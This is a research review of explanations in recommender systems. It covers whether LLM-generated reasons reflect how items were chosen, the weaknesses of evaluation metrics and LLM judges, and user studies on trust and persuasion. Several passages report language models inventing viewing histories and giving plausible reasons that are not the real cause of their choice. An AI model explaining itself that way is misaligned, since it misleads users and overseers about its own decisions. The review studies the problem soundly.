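In other systems, an ordinary recommender picks the item and a language model only writes the text. How truthful the text can be then depends on what the prompt contains. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) trained the path-finding recommender of Xian and colleagues on film preferences and gave its results to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One path ran from a user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the genre "drama film", then to *Dark Water*. The researchers wrote 18 versions of the prompt, some with the path, some with up to 20 films the user had seen, and some with neither.

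When the prompt contained the path, the model used only the path, even if the viewing history was there too. When the prompt contained nothing about the user, the model's explanation cited a made-up viewing history or favourite genre. A larger and a smaller model behaved the same way. Including the path prevents this, but the path explains only how the film became a candidate.

*From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recommender whose numbers people can interpret. The recommender describes each user as a blend of a few user types, and each type has a predicted rating from one to five stars for every film. If someone is 60% type 1 and 40% type 2, and the types would give a film 4.8 and 3.6 stars, the prediction is 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.6, or 4.32. A language model first writes a description of each type from its ratings, then a reason of at most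 two sentences for each recommended film.

The prompt told the model to spark curiosity and not to mention the user types' weights, so the model turned readable numbers into friendly advice. The explanations also didn't mention that, to add variety, the system drew the three films it showed at random from as many as 20 with a predicted rating of at least 4, with better odds for higher ratings. Chance therefore partly determined which films a user saw. In another version, the language model was given only the films the user had liked. Manderlier and colleagues say those explanations don't represent the recommender's reasoning, because the recommender doesn't work directly from liked films.

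A developer can also give the language model the list of films that a counterfactual search has found to be decisive. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* does this because the lists are too long to show users, averaging 10 to 21 titles on film-rating data, depending on the search method. The language model received the years and genres of up to 20 decisive films and up to 20 others from the user's history, and summarized how the decisive ones differed.

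The summary lost much of the accuracy. On average, the sentence fitted only 29% to 52% of the decisive films, depending on the search method and the language model. One explanation, which received full marks for language, gave the user's viewing of comedies from the 1980s and 1990s as the reason. That description fitted 25% of the decisive films but 45% of the others.

### Recommending and explaining in one step

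When a chatbot suggests headphones and gives a reason, the same model writes both. It takes a request, perhaps some history and a list of products, and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the product's name comes first, the reason after it can't have influenced the choice. *Neutralizing Popularity Bias in LLM-based Recommendation via Counterfactual Reasoning Guidelines* (2025) calls this a faithfulness gap, because a plausible explanation written afterwards mainly rationalises the decision. It proposes having the model recommend according to written guidelines, then showing users those guidelines.

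Other developers make the model write the reason before the item. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, trained small models this way at SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company. On Amazon office products, their model named the right next purchase 5.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the best competing method. It was also more accurate when it wrote the reason first than when it named only the item, so writing the reason affected the choice.

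That doesn't make the text an accurate account of the choice. The training examples came from GPT-4o, which had been shown what the customer bought next and asked why the purchase made sense. The small model therefore learned to write reasons that another model had made up after the purchase. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues at Tencent (2026) moved the reasoning into training, so that the finished recommender writes none before it answers. They report no loss of accuracy. If a recommender can choose just as well without written reasoning, that reasoning needn't contain the considerations that decide its choice.

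*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists displaying the model's written reasoning as a main way of making recommenders based on language models understandable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about language models' explanations of themselves. A model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached that answer, and it may tend to write what the user wants to hear.

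A user's viewing history often supports more than one prediction. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) describes a capable model that, given the same history and the same row of suggested titles, wrote one rationale for predicting that the user would play something and another for predicting that the user would skip the row. The researchers had already removed every case with an invented fact. An explanation can therefore be accurate in every detail and still have little to do with the outcome, since equally accurate details would have supported the opposite prediction.

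### What the usual scores measure

Researchers have mostly scored these texts by comparing them with real reviews. BLEU and ROUGE, two measures borrowed from machine translation and summarisation, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. Suppose a shop recommends a phone because of its battery, in the sense that a slightly worse battery would have taken it off the list. The buyer later writes, "The screen is bright and the camera is great." Here are three possible explanations:

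| Explanation | Words shared with the review | True of the phone? | Why it was recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The screen is sharp and the camera is great." | 8 of 9 | Yes | No |
| "The screen is bright and the camera is awful." | 8 of 9 | No | No |
| "It has the long battery life you look for." | 1 of 9 | Yes | Yes |

The only faithful explanation scores lowest by a wide margin, and a false one ties for the highest score. In their 2022 survey, *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and Wen warned that shared words don't tell us whether an explanation is reasonable. BERTScore, a newer measure, compares meanings instead of exact words, but it also scores explanations too highly. The models Kabongo and Guigue tested scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on it, although the references supported at most a third of their statements.

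Checking the text against facts about the item would catch the false claim about the camera. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, compares the attributes a text mentions with the item's data and reports the result under "faithfulness". The first explanation in the table would pass, because this checks whether the text is true of the phone, not whether it gives the real reason the system recommended it.

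Another common method is to have language models grade the explanations. Park and colleagues used GPT-4o, which had also written their training examples, and it gave 76% of their recommender's reasons the top mark. Wardatzky and colleagues tested the method by having 14 language models rate explanations on six questions, such as whether the text helps the user understand the recommendation. They also had 216 people rate five kinds of explanation. Agreement among the models never exceeded 0.30, on a scale where researchers want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

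Both people and language models gave high marks to explanations with made-up content. People's favourites, at 3.63 out of 5, came from a prompt that asked for transparency but contained neither the path nor the user's history, so the model had to make up anything it wrote about them. Explanations based only on the true path came last with both groups, at 3.12 from people and 2.61 from the language models. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the true-path explanations averaged a single sentence and both groups preferred longer texts. The participants were also judging recommendations made for other people, so they had little chance to notice a made-up taste.

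### Changing what the explanation names

The deletion test for computed reasons also works for a written one, provided the text names something specific enough to delete.

In *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026), Cao, Dombe and colleagues at Walmart studied groceries that customers might buy again. They gave a language model a card with 28 facts about each customer and product, such as how often the customer had bought the product and how many days had passed since the last purchase. The model had to score the chance of another purchase, name exactly three of the facts as its strongest evidence and write a short explanation. The researchers then replaced those three facts with typical values, ran two conventional rankers on the altered data and measured how much worse the rankings became. A larger drop in ranking quality meant that the chosen facts mattered more.

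The table shows one ranker's loss in NDCG over the top five places without the facts. A negative number means the ranking improved.

| What chose the three facts | Instacart | Dunnhumby | Company data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.019 |
| TreeSHAP, a method that can see inside the ranker | 0.039 | 0.084 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.012 | −0.015 | 0.074 |
| GPT-4o | 0.046 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
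| GPT-4o with percentiles added to the card | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.102 |

The language models' choices were far better than chance on the company's own data but close to worthless on the Dunnhumby grocery data, where TreeSHAP found facts that mattered a lot. Each dataset had only 100 customers, so the small differences mean little, but the gap between TreeSHAP and the language models on Dunnhumby is large.

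The writing was much more reliable than the choice of facts. In 3,599 explanations for Instacart customers, 95% of the kinds of evidence in the text matched the facts the model selected, and 99.6% of the numbers were consistent with the card. A statement such as "You bought this in four of your last six orders" would almost always be correct, but the number of orders might have little bearing on what the customer does next.

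Cao and colleagues hid the facts from the two rankers but not from the language model. Their test therefore shows whether the fact cited in a reason helps to predict purchases, though GPT-4o's own score may have depended on other facts on the card. Hiding a fact can also understate its importance, because related facts remain. For example, the number of purchases in the past 90 days gives much the same information as the overall rate.

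Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, tested language models that choose and explain in one step. They gave four models the ratings of a group of four people for 25, 50 or 75 items, and asked each model to recommend ten items to the group and explain how it had chosen them. The 1,500 groups were fictitious, the ratings were random numbers, and the items had no names or genres. To check how the models had chosen, the researchers compared each list with the lists that standard rules would give, such as picking the items with the highest average rating.

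Phi, a Microsoft model, described averaging ratings in 94% to 99% of its explanations, and its lists roughly followed that rule. On a measure where a list that followed the averages exactly would score 1.0, Phi's lists scored 0.91 with 25 items and 0.81 with 75, while random lists scored 0.67 and 0.41. Google's Gemma also usually described averaging, but with 25 items its lists were closer to what it would get by picking the items with the highest single rating.

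The explanations also changed with the length of the list. Llama's mentioned similarity between users or items in 26% of cases with 25 items and 75% with 75 items. Over the same range, the share of Mistral's that mentioned diversity rose from 11% to 64%, although items without names or genres give little basis for judging diversity. Waterschoot and colleagues think the models may have been mixing several criteria as the list grew. Their data can't show whether this happened, because a model that tried to average and made mistakes would produce the same lists as one that used another method and called it averaging. All four models were small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and current models would presumably do this arithmetic better.

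### What one-step systems have yet to face

Studies of language models in general have found that their explanations of their own answers are partly true. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's answers with and without its explanations, and the explanations corrected between 11% and 36.5% of the predictors' mistakes. But *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) judges models unreliable when they say what change to the input would reverse their answer. Researchers test such explanations by making the change and asking again in a new conversation, so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. These experiments mostly involve simpler decisions than recommendation. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), for example, covers only choices between two labels, while a shopping assistant may have thousands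 of products to pick from.

Suppose a shopping assistant recommends a pair of headphones in 90 of 100 runs and gives battery life as the reason. To test this explanation fully, researchers delete the battery figure from the listing and run the assistant another 100 times, and it picks the headphones 85 times. They then restore the figure and delete a line saying that the headphones are a best-seller, which the explanation never mentioned, and the assistant picks them only 40 times. The stated reason was true of the headphones, but the best-seller line had a much larger effect on the recommendation.

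In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested how one added sentence affects a language model's choice between two products with the same price, ratings and specifications. They added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one product, then raised its price until the model picked it only half the time. In six of the conditions, the model picked the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, and the price rise needed was between 1.6% and 21.4%. The order of the two products also affected the choice. The models had to answer with a single word, "Left" or "Right", so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have mentioned the sentence in an explanation.

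Cao and colleagues asked for reasons but altered the input of other rankers. Waterschoot and colleagues compared reasons with results but didn't alter the input to see whether the choice would change. Park and colleagues didn't test faithfulness. These four studies leave open whether the reason a one-step recommender gives identifies the input its choice depends on.

Even the full test would miss some influences, because they aren't in the prompt. A model may recommend a famous film partly because it appeared often in the training data, and nobody can delete that from a request. The choice itself may also be unstable. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes recommended one product but preferred another when they later compared the two without knowing where each came from. It also flagged advice that left out facts about the user or added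 unsupported ones, although its word-matching checks sometimes flagged fair paraphrases too.

### Why a good reason may be enough

Many developers don't think the reason for a recommendation matters much to a person choosing a film. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) gives "Based on your purchase history" as an example of an explanation. This may be faithful to the system without helping someone who wonders whether the film is any good. The paper's example of a justification, "It won a famous documentary award", gives that person some evidence of the film's quality, whatever caused the system to recommend it.

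Some evidence suggests that such texts can match people's own reasons. On a dataset in which consumers had stated their reasons for individual choices, RecPIE, the system in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, gave explanations closer to those reasons than competing systems did. The film viewers in the study by Manderlier and colleagues also responded well to both the explanations based on liked films and those drawn from the model. SK Telecom's customers clicked on recommendations with reasons 1.48 times as often as on human-curated ones and 1.61 times as often as on those of an older machine-learning system. But neither alternative came with reasons, so the extra clicks may be due to better items, and clicks only measure persuasiveness.

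I find the argument convincing where the text is true of the item and the user only wants to decide about that item.

It gets weaker when the user wants to use the reason for something else, such as correcting their viewing history. A shopper comparing two equivalent coffee machines may read, correctly, that one is easy to clean, but never learn that the seller's sentence about 10,000 happy customers decided the recommendation, or that the machine costs more than the other. Wording can help a little. "You might like this because" is a weaker claim than "We chose this because", and a language model that sees only the item's description can honestly write only the first.

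## Whether explanations raise trust and acceptance

Developers hope that showing a reason beside an item will make people trust the system more and accept more of its recommendations. Experiments have tested both effects since at least 2000. The results mostly show that explanations help people understand a recommender, but they conflict on trust and acceptance, partly because some experiments were too small to detect an effect of ordinary size, and partly because researchers have used the word "trust" for quite different measurements.

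### Twenty-one explanations for one film

In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000) recommended one film to 78 people and showed them 21 explanations for it. For each explanation, people rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to go and see the film. These ratings measure persuasiveness only through stated intentions, and they do not measure trust in the system.

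The most persuasive explanation was a bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film, with good and bad ratings grouped separately. It scored 5.25, against about 4.5 when the recommendation came with no added data. The second most persuasive was a claim that the system had been right 80% of the time in the past, which was the only explanation not based on actual data.

Four explanations did significantly worse than no explanation. Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) report in *The effects of transparency on trust* that some explanations, such as correlations between items, were hard to understand and lowered acceptance. Giving users an explanation they can't understand may therefore be worse than giving none.

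Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl then ran a second study, in which 86% of 97 respondents wanted to keep the explanations. But the explanations did not measurably improve people's decisions about films.

In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?* (2017), ter Hoeve and colleagues describe a similar gap between what readers of Blendle, a Dutch news service, said and what they did. Readers said they wanted explanations, but in an A/B test comparing readers who were shown reasons with readers who were not, the reasons did not significantly change how often readers opened articles.

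More recent live tests have not settled whether explanations raise trust and acceptance. SK Telecom's trial, for example, added reasons but also changed the recommended items. A clean test would show two random groups the same items in the same order and give reasons to only one group.

### Reasons for paintings

Cramer and colleagues tested trust and acceptance separately, using a recommender for artworks in the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. Users gave artworks one to three stars, and the system suggested others that shared properties such as artist, period or theme with the ones they liked. A faithful explanation was easy to produce because the system chose artworks by those properties.

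One version of the system had a "why?" link that opened a list of the properties a suggestion shared with works the user had rated highly. Another showed a percentage for the system's confidence that the user would be interested. A third showed neither. All users were asked to choose six artworks for a short presentation about their own taste.

Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire with scales from 1 to 7. They also answered a question about delegation: if they could have a free print from the half of the collection they had not seen, would they rather spend two minutes going through a catalogue by hand or pick one of three works suggested by the system? The table gives the median score for each group and the number of people who chose the system.

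| Measure | No explanation (22 people) | "Why?" link (19 people) | Percentage (19 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended works among the six chosen | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust in the system | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Perceived competence of the system | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Intention to use it again | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Would let the system suggest the print | 11 | 10 | 11 |

People with the "why?" link chose significantly more of the recommended works, but they did not trust the system significantly more and were no more willing to delegate to it. Cramer and colleagues found no correlation between acceptance of the recommendations and acceptance of the recommender, and concluded that researchers should distinguish the two.

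Both halves of that result call for caution. The researchers excluded 22 of the 82 participants, some because the system had given them no recommendations. They also excluded anyone in the "why?" group who had never used the link. They had no equivalent way to remove incurious people from the group without a link, so the "why?" group may have contained more people who were already interested in the recommendations. The percentage group also had a median of two recommended works, but the difference from one was not significant. A difference of one artwork doesn't mean much in groups this small.

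It is also uncertain that the "why?" link had no effect on trust. The median scores for trust, competence and intention to use were each half a point higher with the link. None of these differences was significant, but all three were in the direction the researchers had predicted.

The experiment also tested whether people understood the system. Those with the "why?" link rated their own understanding at 4.9 on average, compared with 4.4 for those without an explanation. The researchers also counted correct statements about the system in interviews with 21 people from these two groups, and people with the link did better here too. But the correlation between felt and actual understanding was only 0.005, so people who were more confident that they understood the system were no more likely to be right. One participant without an explanation thought the system relied on other people's tastes,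 which it did not use.

Some people also learned from the explanations that a high rating for an Asian artwork brought more works with related themes. They wanted variety, so they started rating Asian art lower than they thought it deserved. Explanations can therefore alter the data that the recommender learns from.

Cramer and colleagues suggested three reasons why trust had not risen. The stakes were low, since the worst outcome was a dull painting. People could judge a painting on sight, so they had little need to rely on the system. The system also seemed only moderately competent, at an average of 4.07 out of 7, perhaps because it had information about artists and themes while people liked works for their colours or a link to their family history.

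### Advice from the police

In two larger experiments, explanations did raise trust. The Dutch police have an online tool that assesses reports of trade fraud, such as purchases from fake web shops. For *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025), Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues built a mock version and tested it on representative samples. Participants filed a report, received a recommendation and decided whether to go ahead with an official complaint.

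Some of the 717 participants in the first experiment read how the system worked in general, some read the reasons for the particular recommendation, and some read both. Any explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested instructions on how to get the result they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations*, a 2021 summary by Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, calls the increase in the first experiment major and the effect of the instructions "limited but real".

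It's less clear whether the content of the explanation mattered. ALGOPOL's *Research into Value-Sensitive and Transparent Algorithmization in the Police* (2021), a page from the project behind the work, reports that giving reasons for the specific decision had a substantial effect, while describing the procedure had only a small one. The 2025 article stresses that every form of explanation worked, and suggests that people may respond to seeing the government make an effort.

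If effort is what counts, a poor reason could raise trust as much as a good one. In their film study, Manderlier and colleagues mention a similar pattern that psychologists call the "because effect", in which people comply with a request more often when it comes with a reason, even a trivial one. The police experiments can't show whether this happened, because every participant received the same recommendation and had no chance to trust good advice and reject bad advice.

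Police officers reacted differently from citizens. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing, which forecasts crime from data. Explanations did not affect their trust. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition.

The difference may have arisen because the officers already had an opinion. Someone who has lost money to a fake web shop may have little idea whether a complaint makes sense, so the explanation is most of the evidence they have. An officer can compare the advice with years of experience, just as Cramer's participants could look at the painting.

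### Understanding rises, and trust only sometimes

Two newer experiments, on recommenders for entertainment and news, form part of Wang's doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Is explanation the cure?* (2026). The film experiment, which also appeared separately as *When recommendations are explainable* (2026), tracked the eye movements of 277 people as they viewed a film recommender. Participants saw a local explanation, a global one, a joint explanation combining the two, or none. Some explanations were text only and others were illustrated.

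Viewers given one joint explanation read that the software had compared the film's features with their profile and that this science-fiction film was a 75% fit. Joint explanations produced the best understanding, both self-reported and tested. Neither the local nor the global version did better than the other. Joint explanations in plain text also raised trust by a modest but significant amount, but the gain disappeared when the researchers added illustrations.

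Eye tracking showed that people who looked at an explanation for longer understood the system better but didn't trust it more, which may help explain why the results for understanding and trust differed. A designer who gets users to study an explanation carefully may therefore improve their understanding without increasing their trust.

Pictures don't always do harm, and can lead to more trust than text. In *Visual or Textual* (Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026), 54 people used a recommender that suggests videos and articles to students based on concepts the students have marked as not understood. Everyone saw the same information as text and as interactive graphics, such as coloured bands that showed how closely a video matched each concept. People found the two about equally transparent but trusted the system more with the graphics. Here the graphics carried the information, while Wang's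 illustrations accompanied a text that already contained it. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether either format is better than none.

Wang's news experiment compared joint text explanations with no explanations, in an online sample with quotas to resemble the Dutch population. Explanations again improved understanding, but their effect on trust depended on the reader's AI competence, which Wang defines as a person's knowledge of AI, practical skills with it and attitudes towards it. Readers with more competence learned more from the explanations and in some cases trusted the system more. Readers with less competence generally gained little understanding, and their trust hardly changed.

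In a separate survey of the Dutch population, Wang found that the groups with the least knowledge and skill were typically older and less educated. These groups probably need the most help understanding opaque systems, but a standard explanatory text seems to help them least.

However, this finding partly follows from how competence is defined, which includes a positive attitude towards AI. Readers who score highly may simply like AI, and would probably rate an AI recommender favourably whatever it displayed. Highly competent readers did rate the system better both with and without explanations.

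An exploratory analysis in the thesis also suggests that explanations improved readers' actual understanding, which in turn improved their felt understanding, and that felt understanding was associated with more trust. Cramer's 21 interviews showed no link between felt and actual understanding, but such a small sample could easily miss a weak link. Wang interprets the thesis result as a possible sign of calibrated trust, but the questionnaires measured how much people trusted the system, and nobody checked whether it deserved that much trust.

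### The average effect and how easily a study can miss it

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies of many kinds of AI, not only recommenders, to estimate the correlation between explainability and trust. The average correlation was 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. The paper's scale classes correlations from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak, although the paper also calls this result moderate.

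In an experiment with two equal groups, one of which gets explanations, a correlation of 0.196 would mean that the average person with an explanation trusts the system more than about 66% of the people without one. If explanations had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

The results also vary a lot from study to study. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is chance. They put the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about 0.01 and 0.38. Depending on the setting, the effect of explanations on trust may range from practically nothing to almost twice the average.

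With 22 people in one group and 19 in the other, Cramer and colleagues had roughly one chance in three of detecting an effect of average size. Their result is therefore weak evidence that giving reasons leaves trust unchanged. Trust was half a point higher in the "why?" group, which was not statistically significant but is about what one would expect if the average effect were present. The police experiments had hundreds of participants each and were much more likely to detect an effect of that size.

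The average correlation doesn't show what causes what. In Cramer's experiment, people who felt they understood the system also trusted it more. Part of that link may come from general goodwill, since someone who likes a system will probably rate it highly for both clarity and reliability. Studies that only collect both ratings can therefore find a correlation even where adding an explanation would have no effect. Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires.

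*Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues, 2024) examined 124 papers from 2017 to 2022, with 158 user studies of explanations in recommender systems, and found that the participants often don't represent the people who use such systems. Researchers commonly recruit through crowdsourcing sites, and workers on the largest of these, Amazon Mechanical Turk, are younger and have higher incomes than average for their country.

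Individual studies show the same pattern. Cramer and colleagues recruited participants through their personal and professional contacts, and 63% had or were pursuing an academic degree. Ain and colleagues advertised at universities and through academic networks, and their participants' average age was 29. Manderlier and colleagues used students and staff of their own university. If Wang is right that people with more AI competence gain the most from explanations, results from samples like these will tend to overstate the effect on everybody else.

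### Higher stakes

Cramer and colleagues expected transparency to matter more when users have something to lose from a mistake. This is reasonable, because people who risk nothing have little need for trust. The police experiments seem to fit this expectation, since a victim of fraud has more to lose than someone choosing paintings.

Explanations don't always affect trust much, even when the decision is serious. *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* describes an online experiment with a mock job-matching system called JobMatcher. The researchers gave a job match flaws that could damage trust and varied how the system explained them. The explanations had only a limited effect on trust, although a bad job match can harm a person's livelihood.

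*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations in predictive policing with retired police officers and people without police experience. The combined explanations raised the officers' own sense of trust but did not lead to better decisions.

| Experiment | What the advice was about | Effect of explanations on trust |
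|---|---|---|
| Cramer and colleagues | Paintings for a short presentation | No significant effect |
| Wang, films | Which film to watch | Rose with joint text explanations |
| Wang, news | Which articles to read | Depended on AI competence |
| Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues | Whether to report online fraud | Rose with every type |
| *The challenge of understanding explanations for user trust in AI* | Job matches | Limited |
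| Selten and colleagues | Police work, for serving officers | No effect |
| *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* | Police work, for retired officers and lay people | Felt trust rose for officers with the combined form |

The table runs roughly from trivial to serious decisions, and the effect on trust does not grow from top to bottom. Stakes may still matter, but they can't explain the differences alone. A slightly better explanation is whether people can judge the advice without being given reasons for it. Citizens with a fraud complaint are less able to do so than serving officers or people looking at paintings. But no experiment in the table varied this deliberately, and the job study is hard to place because applicants know a good deal about which jobs suit them and little about the vacancy.

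### How good the recommendations already are

A clear explanation may show users the flaws of a weak system. In Cramer's study, for example, an art expert found the system's criteria too simplistic and disagreed with some of the labels. If many people had reacted this way, the "why?" group should have thought the system less competent than the others did. That group did not, so exposed flaws probably were not the main reason trust stayed flat.

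The percentages showed users that the system was less than 50% sure of its suggestions during most of a session, because it was still learning. One participant liked a work that the system was 8% sure about and disliked one at 27%. Some people became less inclined to trust the system, while another appreciated that it showed its uncertainty and did not push its suggestions. A designer who wants more trust would remove the percentages, but one who wants calibrated trust might keep them, since the system really was unsure, and look for a clearer way to say so.

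Few experiments vary both how well a system performs and how much it explains. *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?* (2026) varied both in an experiment where 227 single people in the United States answered questions on a fictitious dating site. The site said it normally found five "Top Picks" per person, then showed some people five, others two and others ten. Within each group, some people could read a detailed explanation of the matching, some a brief one and some none.

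When the site found only two matches instead of the promised five, people trusted it more if they got a detailed explanation, according to both the published abstract and Penn State's news report, *To explain or not?* The two sources differ on the other cases. According to the abstract, detailed explanations also helped when the site found ten matches, and brief ones worked better when it found five. According to the news report, a simple explanation was enough when the site found ten, and people needed none when it found five.

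The experiment divided 227 people into nine groups of about 25, so the finer patterns in the results could easily be noise. It also varied the number of matches rather than their quality. A user who gets ten unsuitable matches, more than the site promised, may still be disappointed.

The result for two matches is plausible because people look for an explanation when something surprises them, not when a system does what they expected. A streaming service may therefore benefit more from explaining an odd suggestion than from explaining why it recommended the next film in a series the viewer already follows.

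However, a good explanation for a poor result can lead users to trust a system more than they should. Cramer and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling people why an automated tool might make errors raised their trust in it, even when that was not appropriate. In the dating study, too, a site that delivered less than half of what it had promised regained users' trust by describing its algorithm, although the description added no matches.

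### What counted as trust

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies asked about trust. Cramer's scale had ten statements, such as "I can depend on the system", and people in every group answered them. Manderlier and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with a sentence that began "Thanks to the explanation, I trust the system more". That wording is leading, and people who saw no explanation could not answer it, so there is no comparison group.

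Their film study of 326 participants did ask everyone for an opinion of the recommended films, and explanations made no significant difference. Each film already came with a synopsis, and the median opinion was 4 out of 5 in every group, which left limited room for improvement. People who saw explanations tended to say that these made them more likely to watch the film. Explanations might therefore make people more willing to try a film without improving their opinion of it, but the study recorded only what people said, not whether they watched the films.

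The participants also found explanations based on films they had liked more transparent than explanations based on the model itself, although the model did not work directly from liked films. The differences were small. Still, people's ratings of transparency do not show whether an explanation is faithful to how the system works, and neither does any trust they base on it.

Trust also has several parts, and an explanation may affect only one of them. Cramer and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Wang and Benbasat with a system that recommended digital cameras. When the system explained how it reasoned, people believed more strongly that it was competent and that it meant well. When it justified its questions and final recommendation by the customer's needs, only the belief that it meant well was reported to increase. When it explained the trade-offs between features and price, people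 thought it had more integrity. Whether a study finds that justifications raise trust could therefore depend on whether it measures belief in the system's good intentions or only in its competence.

In the police experiments, trust included whether people followed the recommendation, which is a measure of acceptance. In Cramer's interviews, participants said they trusted the system but still preferred to choose artworks themselves, mostly because they didn't feel there were too many to look through.

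The inconsistency goes well beyond these studies. Wardatzky and colleagues found that papers often named or defined the same effect differently, so they sorted results by the question participants had answered wherever they could find it. They judged the methods too varied for a meta-analysis of explanations in recommender systems. Atf and Lewis did calculate an average for AI in general, but it combines measurements that may not be comparable, which probably explains some of the spread in their results.

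Even a perfect questionnaire about trust would not measure whether the trust is deserved. Suppose 70 of a system's 100 recommendations are right for the user. Without explanations, she follows 60 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, so she makes the right choice 70 times, counting the 10 bad ones she rejects. With explanations, she follows 68 of the good ones and 28 of the bad ones. She accepts 96 recommendations instead of 80 and would no doubt report more trust, but she still makes the right choice 70 times.

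Appropriate trust means accepting recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. To measure it, researchers need some recommendations that they know are wrong. A policing study with retired officers tested three forms of explanation, and none produced appropriate trust, although one made the officers feel more trust.

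## Explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation that oversells a film or a camera can lead the user to waste an evening or several hundred pounds and miss what she would have chosen instead. Chen and colleagues classify effectiveness as an aim of explanation that serves users, and persuasiveness as one that serves sellers and other providers.

### Rating an item before and after trying it

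Comparing the user's ratings before and after trying an item, as Bilgic and Mooney do, puts a number on the loss. Suppose she rates three films this way on a five-point scale:

| Film | Rating from the explanation | Rating after watching | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Third | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 4.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 |

The explanations made the user overestimate the films by 1.33 points on average. The film she expected least from was also the best, so with time for only one, she would have picked a worse film. If the explanations had raised her estimate of every film by exactly one point, she would still have picked the best one, though she might have watched it when she would rather have read a book.

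Errors can also cancel out in an average. If a user overrates one film by two points and underrates another by two, the average difference is zero, although both explanations misled her. Researchers therefore also average the sizes of the differences, ignoring direction, and check whether items with high first ratings also get high second ratings.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, used this measure to compare three ways of explaining book recommendations. The first was a chart of how readers with similar tastes had rated the book, the second listed keywords the book shared with the user's profile, and the third listed the user's past books that had most influenced the recommendation. Participants could not read whole books during the experiment, so they looked at information about them online before rating them again.

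The neighbour chart, which showed how similar readers had rated a book, led people to overrate the books, while keywords and past books gave them a more accurate idea. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl had found a chart of this kind the most persuasive of their 21 explanations. People probably overrated the books because a system based on similar readers recommends what those readers liked, so the chart looks good for almost every recommendation.

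### Personalised reasons can please more than they help

In four experiments with 33 to 48 people each, Tintarev and Masthoff tested whether personalising explanations makes them more useful. Participants first said what mattered to them, such as actors and genres for films or price and zoom for cameras. The researchers then picked items at random, so that people would also see some that did not suit them.

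One group received a basic explanation. For films this was whether the film was on a list of the best-rated titles, and for cameras it was a chart of customer ratings. A second group read about features the researchers had chosen without regard to the person, and a third read about the features that person cared about. In the first three experiments people "tried" the item by reading Amazon reviews, and in the fourth they watched short films. All ratings ran from 1 to 7.

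| Experiment | Gap, basic | Gap, general features | Gap, personalised | Liked, basic | Liked, general features | Liked, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first test | 1.38 | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.38 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, second test | – | 0.96 | 1.33 | – | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 1.77 | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.83 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films, watched | 1.09 | 1.78 | 1.69 | 2.55 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

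The gap is the average size of the difference between the two ratings, so smaller is better. "Liked" is how highly people rated the explanation before they tried the item. The second film test has no basic figures because most of that group dropped out or clicked through.

In the first three experiments, people liked the personalised explanations best but judged items most accurately from the general ones. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant only for cameras, where the general version gave everyone the price, brand and type, a combination that matched only 8% of participants' choices.

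People could also say that they had no opinion. For cameras, they did so in 16.7% of cases with general features but only 1.6% with personalised ones. Personalised features made nearly everyone feel able to judge a camera, but their judgements were less accurate.

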